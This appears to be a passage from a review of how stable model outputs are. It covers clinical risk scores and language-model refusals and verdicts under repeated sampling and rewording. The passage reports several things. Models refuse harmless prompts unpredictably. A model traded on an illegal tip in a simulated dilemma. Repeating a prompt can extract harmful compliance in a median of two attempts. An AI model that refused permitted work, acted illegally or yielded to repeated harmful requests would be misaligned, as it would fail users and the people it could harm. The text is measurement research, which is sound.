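Qwen3's scores were the least stable of the six models on every task. It was the most accurate at predicting death but the least accurate at predicting decompensation. The version of GPT-2 that predicts records had the most stable scores on five tasks but was the least accurate at predicting death.

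Keoliya and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that there is a critical trade-off between accuracy and stability. In predicting transfers to intensive care, XGBoost nearly matched the most accurate model and was far more stable than most of the others. In predicting low glucose, the most stable model was also the most accurate.

The size of Qwen3's disadvantage is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of rates. The table above uses the appendix rates, where Qwen3's are 1.5 to 13 times those of the next least stable model. The main results give Qwen3 rates of 10.67 for high potassium and 11.68 for low glucose, more than 400 times those of the next model. These are 38 and 47 times the appendix rates, so they can't be explained by a simple mix-up between minutes and hours, which would make them 60 times as high. The main results also list Qwen3's rate for intensive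 care as 1.3675, which the appendix lists as its number of flips. The appendix is therefore probably the better source for the rates, although it has mistakes in some accuracy figures.

Flip counts give a different ranking. Qwen3's scores crossed the threshold of 0.5 most often on four tasks, averaging 5.0 flips per patient for decompensation. But GPT-2 flipped more often for intensive care (1.62 against 1.37) and death (2.79 against 1.69), despite its much lower rates of change. This could happen if GPT-2's scores hovered around 0.5, as in the first series above.

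But some of the flip counts are hard to believe. For death, the random forest has an F1 score of zero, so it correctly flagged no patients at a threshold of 0.5. Yet its scores reportedly crossed that threshold 0.78 times per patient.

### Sampling noise and short gaps

Of the six models, only Qwen3 writes its score as text. Keoliya and colleagues sampled that text at a temperature of 0.6, so Qwen3 could give two different scores for the same record. The other five calculate their scores without random sampling.

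Very little noise is enough to produce the rates in the table. Suppose a language model answers 0.25 half the time and 0.30 the other half, whatever the new data contain. Two successive scores then differ by 0.05 half the time, so the average step is 0.025. If the scores are five minutes apart, that is a rate of 0.3 per hour, about the same as Qwen3's highest. (This assumes that CAREBench's rates are per hour, as the definition suggests.)

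Noise this small can't explain the flips, because a score that alternates between 0.25 and 0.30 never crosses 0.5. Qwen3's scores must have been close to 0.5 or varied more widely. Wider variation could still be random, if the model's reasoning about the same record sometimes leads to "no, 0.25" and sometimes to "yes, 0.85". Scoring the same record repeatedly would measure this randomness, but CAREBench reports no repeated scores, so its results don't show how much of Qwen3's instability is an overreaction to new measurements.

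Dividing the change in a score by the time between updates exaggerates random noise when updates are close together. A change of 0.1 is a rate of 0.6 per hour if it happens over ten minutes, but 6 per hour if it happens over one. When a score rises smoothly, a shorter gap also means a smaller change, so the rate isn't inflated. But random noise is just as large after one minute as after ten, so its rate doubles each time the gap halves. Short gaps alone can't explain why Qwen3 did worse than the other models, since all of them scored the same kinds of records, but they can exaggerate the difference between a noisy model and a smooth one.

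The rate also depends on how often a hospital takes measurements. Keoliya and colleagues note that models usually get worse stability scores on densely recorded data. XGBoost's rate was about three times as high on the emergency-department records, where staff chart vital signs every minute, as on the sparser records for potassium and glucose. If a model issues a score only every 15 minutes, no two scores are within ten minutes of each other, so there are no pairs to average, however much the scores change. A report of a local rate should therefore include the typical gap between scores and the number of pairs.

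Scores can also be unstable for reasons other than sampling. Keoliya and colleagues limited Qwen3's input to 16,000 tokens and cut the oldest data from longer records. The median prompt for the intensive-care and death tasks was already 15,000 tokens, so for many patients, adding a new measurement may have removed an old one.

The other cause is a fixed cutoff in the input. Some models first convert measurements into categories, such as normal or high glucose. *INTERVenE* (2026), which presents a model of this kind, examined 9.43 million observations from 57,078 hospital admissions. About 8.3% were very close to a cutoff (for example, glucose between 178 and 182 mg/dL when the cutoff was 180), and nearly half of those were exactly on it. For these observations, a clinically meaningless difference can change the category, though how much the risk score then changes depends on the model.

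### What smoothing gains and costs

Teinemaa and colleagues compared seven methods on 12 tasks, using records from loan applications, hospitals, traffic fines and manufacturing. A single XGBoost classifier that handled cases of every length was the most stable on 11 of them. The least stable methods trained a separate classifier for each number of events, so a different classifier scores the case whenever a new event arrives, and its score may be largely unrelated to the previous one.

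Training choices can also make scores steadier. When the researchers chose XGBoost's settings for both accuracy and agreement between five training runs, instead of for accuracy in a single run, temporal stability rose on 8 of the 12 tasks, but accuracy fell on 11. When the task was to predict whether a sepsis patient would need intensive care, stability rose from 0.995 to 1.000 and the AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.683. On another sepsis task, the tuned model was also almost perfectly steady, with a stability of 1.000, but its AUROC was 0.490, slightly worse than chance.

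Smoothing works on the scores themselves and leaves the model as it is. In *exponential smoothing*, each new smoothed score is a weighted average of the latest raw score $\hat y_t$ and the previous smoothed score:

$$s_t = w\,\hat y_t+(1-w)\,s_{t-1}.$$

A smaller *w* smooths the scores more. Teinemaa and colleagues use α for the weight of the old score, so their α = 0.8 is the same as *w* = 0.2. If a patient's risk is constant and the raw scores vary only through independent random noise, setting *w* to 0.2 reduces the average step by about 85%.

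In the experiments, smoothing consistently improved temporal stability, and stronger smoothing improved it more. On most tasks it also reduced accuracy, because the smoothed score responded slowly to events that brought real information. On the smaller datasets, accuracy stayed about the same or rose. The methods with separate classifiers gained the most, often in both stability and accuracy, presumably because much of what smoothing removed was disagreement between classifiers.

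To calculate the delay, suppose a patient's true risk jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the raw score follows immediately, and the alert threshold is 0.5.

| Update after the jump | Raw score | Smoothed score, *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.57 |

The raw score sets off the alert at the first update, and the smoothed score sets it off at the fourth. With an update every 15 minutes, smoothing delays the alert by 45 minutes. The delay is longer for smaller jumps. If the risk rises only to 0.6, the smoothed score does not cross 0.5 until the eighth update, a delay of 105 minutes.

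Such delays can matter for treatment. Keoliya and colleagues cite studies of sepsis in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4–9% increase in mortality. A late score may also discourage staff who have already noticed that something is wrong. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) reports that nurses find it hard to justify concern about a patient when a prediction model has not reached its trigger. A stability result for smoothed scores is therefore incomplete without the delay in minutes. A tester can measure this delay by inserting artificial jumps of several sizes into recorded scores.

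Another option is to leave the score unchanged and use two thresholds for the alert. If the alert starts at 0.55 and ends only when the score falls below 0.45, the series 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53 causes no flips, and a jump to 0.9 still raises the alert at the first update. The drawback is that a patient whose risk settles at 0.52 never triggers the alert.

### From a score every five minutes to an alarm

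Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, describe an intensive-care system that also acts on the alarm instead of the score. The system, circEWS, estimates every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next eight hours. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees and 112 variables, including blood pressure, lactate and drug doses. A simple threshold could set off an alarm every five minutes for as long as the risk stayed high, so circEWS follows three rules:

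1. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.
2. It then suppresses further alarms for 30 minutes.
3. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers during that time, it cancels the silence and can raise a new alarm after 25 minutes.

The researchers also kept brief fluctuations from changing the outcome that the model learns to predict. They looked at a 45-minute window around each moment and counted the patient as in circulatory failure only if each condition, such as low blood pressure, held for at least 30 of those minutes.

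Hyland and colleagues developed circEWS with the records of 36,098 admissions to a hospital in Bern. They chose a threshold at which it warned of 90% of circulatory failures, and 29.6% of its alarms were correct. It raised an alarm about every 16 hours per patient, so each patient had roughly one false alarm per day. It identified 82% of the failures more than two hours in advance.

These figures come from old records, so they don't show whether the alarms would help patients. They may also understate the system's precision, because an alarm counts as false if treatment prevented the failure.

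Silencing limits repeated alarms without delaying the first one, but it does not make the score steadier. If a score stays above the threshold for eight hours, circEWS raises about 16 alarms instead of 96. It also raises about 16 if the score crosses the threshold at every five-minute update, so the number of alarms alone does not show whether the score was steady.

A single stray score can still set off an alarm. If a system scores a low-risk patient 288 times a day, and each score independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, it will raise almost three false alarms a day. Requiring two high scores in a row would reduce this to about one a month but delay alarms by five minutes. The reduction is smaller if errors persist from one score to the next.

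Hyland and colleagues' way of counting successes also favours unstable scores in one respect. A circulatory failure counts as predicted if there was any alarm between eight hours and five minutes before it, even if the score crossed the threshold for only one update and nurses would have dismissed the alarm. An unstable score's extra crossings reduce precision when no failure follows, so recall and precision need to be read together. A stricter test would require the score to stay high for some time after the alarm.

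### Alarms and the people who answer them

Frequent alarms can lead staff to ignore the correct ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Many false or unhelpful alerts interrupted nurses and added to their work. Some staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled real deterioration, and some switched them off. This is good evidence that alarms caused by unstable scores would do harm. It doesn't show how much of the existing burden comes from instability, because a steady score that is always too high also causes false alarms.

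*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on AI in critical care, proposes that developers and staff agree on an alert budget before training a model. In its example, a model scores the patients in a 20-bed unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of the scores raise an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and if only a fifth of those are useful, about five of the six waste their time. If the unit will accept at most two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores may raise one. The paper stresses that these numbers are only an illustration.

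At the circEWS rate of one alarm every 16 hours per patient, a full 20-bed unit would get 30 alarms a day, of which about 9 would be correct. The total is 15 times the budget in the example, although a unit might accept more alarms for a condition as dangerous as circulatory failure.

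## Measuring refusals and verdicts under repeated sampling

New data may justify a change in a patient's risk score, but a language model that receives exactly the same prompt twice has no new evidence to justify a different decision. The most direct test of a language model's stability is therefore to send it the same prompt many times and count how often it makes each decision. The test works for refusals and for verdicts, such as which side should win a lawsuit or how urgently a patient needs care.

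### From prompts to rates

1. Choose the prompts. A test of refusals needs clearly harmful requests, borderline ones, and harmless ones that sound harmful, because a model can also refuse harmless requests unpredictably.
2. Fix the settings that users will get. These include the model version, the temperature, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and the route, which may be a chat app or an API (the interface through which other software calls the model).
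3. Send each prompt *N* times, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
4. Label every response under rules written in advance, for example as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.
5. Work out the share of each label for each prompt, and only then average over the prompts.

The second step matters because a model can give perfectly repeatable results on each of two routes and still behave differently between them. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score an ethnonationalist, pseudo-scientific claim. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web, but through the API it never refused and gave the same score every time.

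The fourth step adds errors too, because the judges that do the labelling can be unstable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge at temperature 0 gave mixed verdicts on 10 of 50 items over ten identical runs.

Without the fifth step, a tester can't tell whether failures are fixed or random. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 15 clearly harmful biology prompts to 19 models, five times each. GLM-5 refused 55 of the 75 times. It could have refused 11 prompts every time and the other four never, or refused each prompt about three-quarters of the time.

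### The Safety Stability Index

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A labelling judge sorted these into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

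Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* (SSI) is the share of a prompt's responses that have the most common label. If $n_c$ of the *N* responses to prompt *p* have label *c*, then

$$SSI(p)=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}.$$

For one request for copyrighted content, a model refused twice, answered partially 11 times and complied fully 7 times. The index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if its index is below 0.8.

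A model that complies with a harmful request all 20 times also scores 1. Unlike the pairwise flip probability, the index depends on the number of runs. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and complies half the time, the index averages about 0.69 over five runs but 0.59 over 20. For the copyright request above, the pairwise flip probability is about 59%.

The table gives Larsen's results. The last three columns are any-flip shares.

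| Model | Refusals | Mean SSI | Flips over all 20 configurations | Flips over 5 seeds, temperature 0 | Flips over 5 seeds, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received at least two different labels. Models that refused more often were not more stable. Qwen 3 had the highest refusal rate and changed its label on the most prompts, while Gemma was lowest on both measures.

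The 18–28% range combines results from four temperatures, but a deployed model normally runs at a single temperature. When each temperature is considered separately, the average share of prompts with a flip rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Full compliance, however, was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, perhaps because more of the output was incoherent.

These percentages do not represent frontier models. Larsen tested only small open models and warns that larger or proprietary ones may behave differently.

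### Which labels change

A change from a refusal to a cautious partial answer is less serious than a change to full compliance, so Larsen recounted the flips in two ways. The average share of prompts with a flip fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Comparing the three figures shows which labels occurred together for the same prompt.

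| Labels among a prompt's 20 responses | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusals and partial answers only | 13.5% |
| Partial answers and full compliance only | 7.1% |
| Both refusals and full compliance | 4.3% |

More than half of the unstable prompts never got full compliance. Only 4.3% of all prompts got an outright refusal in one run and full compliance in another, the pattern most people probably imagine when they read that a model's refusals are unstable.

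The instability was also concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 such requests, with a mean index of 0.568. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The exact percentages are doubtful because they imply about 132 unstable prompts in the copyright, hacking and misinformation categories alone, but the highest total Larsen reports for any one model is 125. Overlapping categories might explain the difference. Even so, copyright stands out clearly enough that a tester should report it separately from violence or weapons.

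A user who can repeat a prompt may benefit even if a model complies only occasionally. At least one of the 20 responses complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. Larsen calculated that a user would need a median of two attempts to get full compliance in those 454 combinations. The median excludes the other 87% of combinations, where no response complied fully. Many of the combinations that needed few attempts were probably requests for copyrighted text, since models complied fully with those requests 45.9% of the time.

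### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers test electronics under heat or vibration to make rare faults appear sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models, using many repetitions and higher sampling temperatures as the stress. The method, APST, has two phases.

The first phase checks whether failures occur often enough to measure and how many runs the test needs. Broadwater sampled one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, repeatedly on a set of safety prompts. The model failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.

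To compare models in the second phase, Broadwater gave 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024 to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A shallow test imitated ordinary benchmarks by sampling three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The deeper test used 100 responses at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

APST treats each response as an independent trial that fails with probability *p*. The number of failures *k* in *N* responses then follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate and its standard error are

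$$\hat p=\frac{k}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}.$$

Five failures in 100 responses give an estimated failure rate of 5%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Broadwater estimates this rate for each prompt and averages the results.

Two models with similar scores on the shallow test had very different failure rates on the deeper one. The table shows results at temperature 0.

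| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow score (1 is best) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful responses | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Harmful responses and missing refusals | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| Harmful responses, missing refusals and gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Gemma's failure rate was 2.5, 4 or 11 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is a nuisance but not dangerous. Most of Gemma's were responses that gave no harmful instructions but never clearly refused. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, so a higher temperature doesn't always make a stress test harder.

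The number of runs can't explain the contrast in the table, although Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide differences in reliability. Both tests used the same prompts at temperature 0, so three responses should give the same failure rate on average as 100. A score of 0.978 means at most 4.4% of responses failed, even if every failure earned half a point, whereas 19.5% failed in the deeper test. That gap is too large to plausibly be chance, so the two tests probably labelled or scored responses differently.

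Broadwater's (2026) companion paper on the same four models, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, supports this explanation. It reports that with only three responses per prompt, three models failed 7–11% of the time and the fourth about 32%, so even the shallow test found a large difference between models. The extra runs give a better estimate for each prompt, including prompts that fail only occasionally.

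### Incidents per million uses

GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful responses 1.262% of the time, so a million uses like those in the test would produce about 12,620 harmful responses.

This estimate follows Broadwater's method, which assumes that uses are independent and that the settings stay the same. Correlated failures do not change the expected number if the average rate is the same, but they make the actual number much less predictable. With independent uses, the actual number would usually be between about 12,400 and 12,840, but it could be far higher if thousands of people copied the same successful prompt from a website.

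The type of use matters even more. Broadwater's prompts all come from a benchmark of safety risks, while most people ask for things like recipes or help with spreadsheets. If only one use in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the rest were harmless, the expected number would fall from 12,620 to about 13.

### Refusals by frontier models

The frontier models of 2026 refuse clearly harmful requests more consistently than Larsen's small models did. In the test by Weidener and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6 and four Claude models each refused all 75 times. The 95% confidence interval includes failure rates of up to almost 5%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the 75 responses came from only 15 prompts. All of the Claude refusals came from a content filter, so they reflect Anthropic's service more than the models behind it. DeepSeek V3.2 refused only once in 75 attempts,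 which made it almost as repeatable as the models that always refused.

Borderline requests produce more flips. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) screened 7,664 prompts on six commercial models in August 2026. Whenever a model refused a prompt from outside the clearly harmful group, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times. In 399 of about 4,518 such model-prompt pairs (9%), the new replies included both refusals and other responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 144 of the 399, Claude Opus 5 for 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol for 9.

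This screen misses many unstable prompts. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, four new replies will all be refusals in about two cases out of three. A prompt also drops out if the first reply complies. The counts for individual models aren't flip rates, because each model refused a different number of prompts in the first round.

A newer version of a model can be more or less consistent than the one before it. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score the pseudo-scientific claim in 6 of 20 runs at temperature 0, while its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused in 20 runs. By contrast, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which had models choose between certain outcomes and gambles, found that Claude Opus 5 refused no requests, but Opus 5.5 refused up to 33% of them in one group of questions without context. Because the 33% covers a group of questions, it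 doesn't show how often the model both answered and refused the same question.

### Responses to people in crisis

Cantor, Huang and colleagues ran a much more extensive test in March 2026, reported in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They put 30 questions about suicide to each of five chatbots, asking each question 100 times through the API and 100 times in the consumer app, for a total of 30,000 responses. Clinicians had already rated the risk of answering each question. A classifier then labelled each response as direct if it gave specific information or guidance, and as indirect if it refused or deflected.

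The researchers published a rate for every question, so readers can count the questions that got both kinds of response and calculate the pairwise flip probability.

| Model | Mixed questions, API | Pairwise flip probability, API | Mixed questions, app | Pairwise flip probability, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 8 of 30 | 5% | 15 of 30 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 30 | 4% | 3 of 30 | 2% |
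| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 of 30 | 2% | 11 of 30 | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 of 30 | 7% | 8 of 30 | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 30 | 0% | 16 of 30 | 9% |

GPT-5.3 gave direct responses 67% of the time through the API and 63% in the app, but nearly twice as many questions got mixed responses in the app. One of these questions, a very-high-risk one about the lethality of firearms, got a direct answer in 25 of 100 runs. A tester who asked it once would have had a 75% chance of getting an indirect response.

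Claude answered the same question directly in all 100 runs through the API and in none of 100 runs in the app. A developer who tested only the app would therefore misjudge how a product built on the API would behave.

The counts of mixed questions are sensitive to labelling errors, because many of those questions had only one, two or three responses of the rarer kind and the classifier agreed with human coders on 96.3% of a sample. The flip probabilities are less sensitive, since a few wrong labels in 100 hardly change them. Neither measure shows whether a response was harmful. For example, a direct response that points to a crisis line is appropriate when someone asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts.

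An earlier study by McBain and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to a review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, all three declined to answer the very-high-risk questions. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered three of those six questions directly at least 90% of the time through the API.

### Legal and regulatory verdicts

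Refusal tests usually have a preferred answer, but a hard legal case may not, and the concern is then that the result depends on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had a language model summarise the facts and both sides' arguments and change the names, so that the tested models would not recognise the cases. Each model then decided every case 20 times at temperature 0.

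| Model | Cases in which each side won at least once | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was by far the most stable model, but it agreed with the court no more often than GPT-4o did. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 changed its verdict in 14 of 50 cases. It ran at a temperature of 1, the only setting it allowed.

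A legal expert compared opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. The models also differed on which cases were close. Only 24 cases were unstable for all three, though chance alone would have produced about 12. Because the researchers chose cases that had divided the judges, the percentages are weak evidence of how stable the models would be on routine legal questions.

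These models date from 2024, but newer ones still change their verdicts on documents. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested whether models reach the same conclusion about regulatory documents for blood glucose meters. For each of 70 prompts, a model had to decide whether the documents satisfied a requirement, did not satisfy it or left the matter unclear. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two days in October 2026. The table gives the first day's results from each company's own API.

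| Model | Prompts with a changed verdict | Pairwise flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 70 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 of 70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 70 | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 of 70 | 9.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 of 70 | 10.3% |

In one case, Opus 5.5 found a requirement satisfied in one run, not satisfied in the next, and unclear in the other three. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts didn't vary within a day, but they changed from the first day to the second for one or two prompts, depending on the route. Repeating all the runs within an hour would not have revealed this change.

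Suzuki also reduced the amount of reasoning to the lowest setting where a service allowed it. Verdicts then changed on more prompts in seven of eight deployments. For GPT-6 Luna, the number rose from 14 to 42 of the 70 prompts. A company that turns reasoning down to save money should repeat the stability test.

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 twice decided which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. The two runs disagreed on 94 records (8.3%), although the number of records kept differed by only 16. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 were kept in one run and rejected in the other.

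Moral verdicts can be steadier than legal ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured the spread of repeated verdicts on the same scenario, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly spread over the options). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 averaged 0.055. A DeepSeek model was less consistent, giving identical verdicts in 86.6% of scenarios. These figures can't be compared directly with the legal results because the two sets of cases were not equally difficult.

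### Medical urgency

In emergency care, a changed verdict can alter how long a patient waits. *ALLMTS* (2026) presents a triage system based on written medical guidelines. When each of 50 scenarios was run ten times, the system assigned the correct urgency level every time in 47 scenarios and at least once in the other three. A comparison system that searched the web changed its prediction in 13 of the 50. The guideline-based system was more stable and more often right, but 50 scenarios are too few to find rare failures.

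### Deciding what counts as the same answer

The measured flip rate also depends on which part of the output the tester compares. In Suzuki's test, Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited different passages as evidence on 23. The changes in evidence also matter if an expert checks the cited passages before signing off.

Free-text advice has no fixed set of labels, so testers need another way to compare answers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) sent 270 questions to several models ten times each and scored how far the answers supported one another. It counted a question as consistent if the average score over all pairs of answers exceeded 0.5. By this standard, GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The standard is lenient, because if one answer in ten contradicts the other nine, only 9 of the 45 pairs conflict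 and the average can remain well above 0.5.

A pass-or-fail grade can hide even larger differences. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 tasks five times each with agents that order tests and medication in a simulated patient-record system. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 the content of the order changed, such as the dose or the substance to test for. Yet the benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks, so comparing only the grades would have counted those tasks as stable.

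Two Llama runs of the same task produced different orders 78% of the time. For Qwen3 4B at the same temperature, orders differed at least once in 10 of 20 tasks, but only 29% of pairs of runs disagreed. Both models are small and compressed, so these rates show that a grade can hide unstable actions, but they don't show how often this happens with frontier models.

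## Measuring judgments under rewording, linked questions and longer conversations

Running one prompt repeatedly shows how much a model's decision varies by chance, but two people with the same request rarely word it the same way. A tester can therefore also reword the prompt, ask several questions whose answers constrain one another, or continue the conversation after the first answer. The tester needs to know how the second judgment should relate to the first. It should stay the same after a rewording, and answers to linked questions should be logically consistent. If a user objects, whether the judgment should change depends on whether the objection contains a good reason.

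### Building a set of rewordings

If a rewording changes the request, a model that handles both versions correctly will seem to change its judgment. Such changes are easy to miss. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had GPT-4 rephrase questions about the future and removed invalid versions by hand. In one of their published examples, the original question is whether the Cavendish banana's share of "global exports" will fall below 50% by 2035, while the reworded one is about "worldwide banana exports". Literally, "global exports" means everything the world exports, so a model could correctly answer the two questions differently.

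A careful procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the details that determine the correct decision, such as dates, quantities and the purpose of the request.
2. Change one kind of thing at a time (a synonym, the word order, the tone, the layout or a name) and record which.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the model's answers whether a good answer to one version could be a bad answer to the other. Remove the versions that fail, and report how many there were.
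4. Run each wording several times, including the original.

The fourth step separates the effect of the wording from chance. Suppose a model makes a decision with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. One run of each will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same wording will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), averaged over the two wordings. The first probability is higher by (*p* − *q*)², which is the part due to the wording.

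In one simulated moral dilemma, for example, the model plays a trading agent at a company close to bankruptcy and receives an illegal tip about a merger. Llama 3.3 70B traded on the tip in 43.0% of 300 runs when the company was named Meridian Partners, and in 88.3% when it was named Phoenix Asset Management. Two runs with different names would differ about 55% of the time, and two runs with the same name about 35% of the time, so changing the name adds about 20 percentage points to the disagreement rate.

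The same experiment tested seven models on 36 altered versions of the dilemma. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. Three of the other models never traded on it in some versions but did so 70–88% of the time in others. The gap between the lowest and highest rates tends to grow with the number of versions, just as an any-flip share tends to grow with the number of runs. Some versions were complete rewrites with slightly different figures for the company's losses, so they are weaker evidence than versions that changed a name.

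### ParaGuard and semantic confusion

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied rewording on a larger scale. They use the term *semantic confusion* for a model that accepts one phrasing of a harmless request and refuses another. To measure it, they built ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. They drew 2,000 prompts from three existing test sets and generated five rewordings of each, by replacing words, changing the tone, making keywords softer or harsher, or rewriting the whole prompt. Each rewording had to pass three automatic checks:

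- Its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, had a similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's.
- Its overlap with the original in characters was at most 0.90, so that it was more than a cosmetic edit.
- Its average risk score from three moderation models was between 0.30 and 0.70.

The first check is lenient because embeddings capture the topic well, but two questions on the same topic can need different answers, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with alcohol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen without food?" Anonto and colleagues themselves classified 436 prompts as having drifted in meaning from the original.

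They ran each prompt at temperature 0 and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't". For every refused prompt *r*, they then found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings and gave each pair a confusion score:

$$CS(a,r)=0.4\,D+0.1\,P+0.5\,U.$$

Here *a* is the accepted prompt, and *D* is the average distance between the model's embeddings of matching tokens in the two prompts. *P* is the average difference between the probabilities the model gives those tokens. *U* is the difference between the two prompts' perplexities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how improbable each prompt as a whole is under the model.

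The *Confusion Index* of a refused prompt is its average score over the five neighbours:

$$CI(r)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a} CS(a,r).$$

A model's overall Confusion Index is the mean of *CI*(*r*) over all refused prompts. Its *Confusion Rate* is the share of refused prompts with a *CI*(*r*) of at least 0.75, and its *Confusion Depth* is the standard deviation of *CI*(*r*).

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
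|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 8.1% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

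Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but Mistral's Confusion Rate was about 100 times as high. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with equal refusal rates can have very different boundaries between what they accept and what they refuse. The gap in Confusion Rate overstates the difference between these two models, whose average indices differ by only 10%. The gap is so large because the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's.

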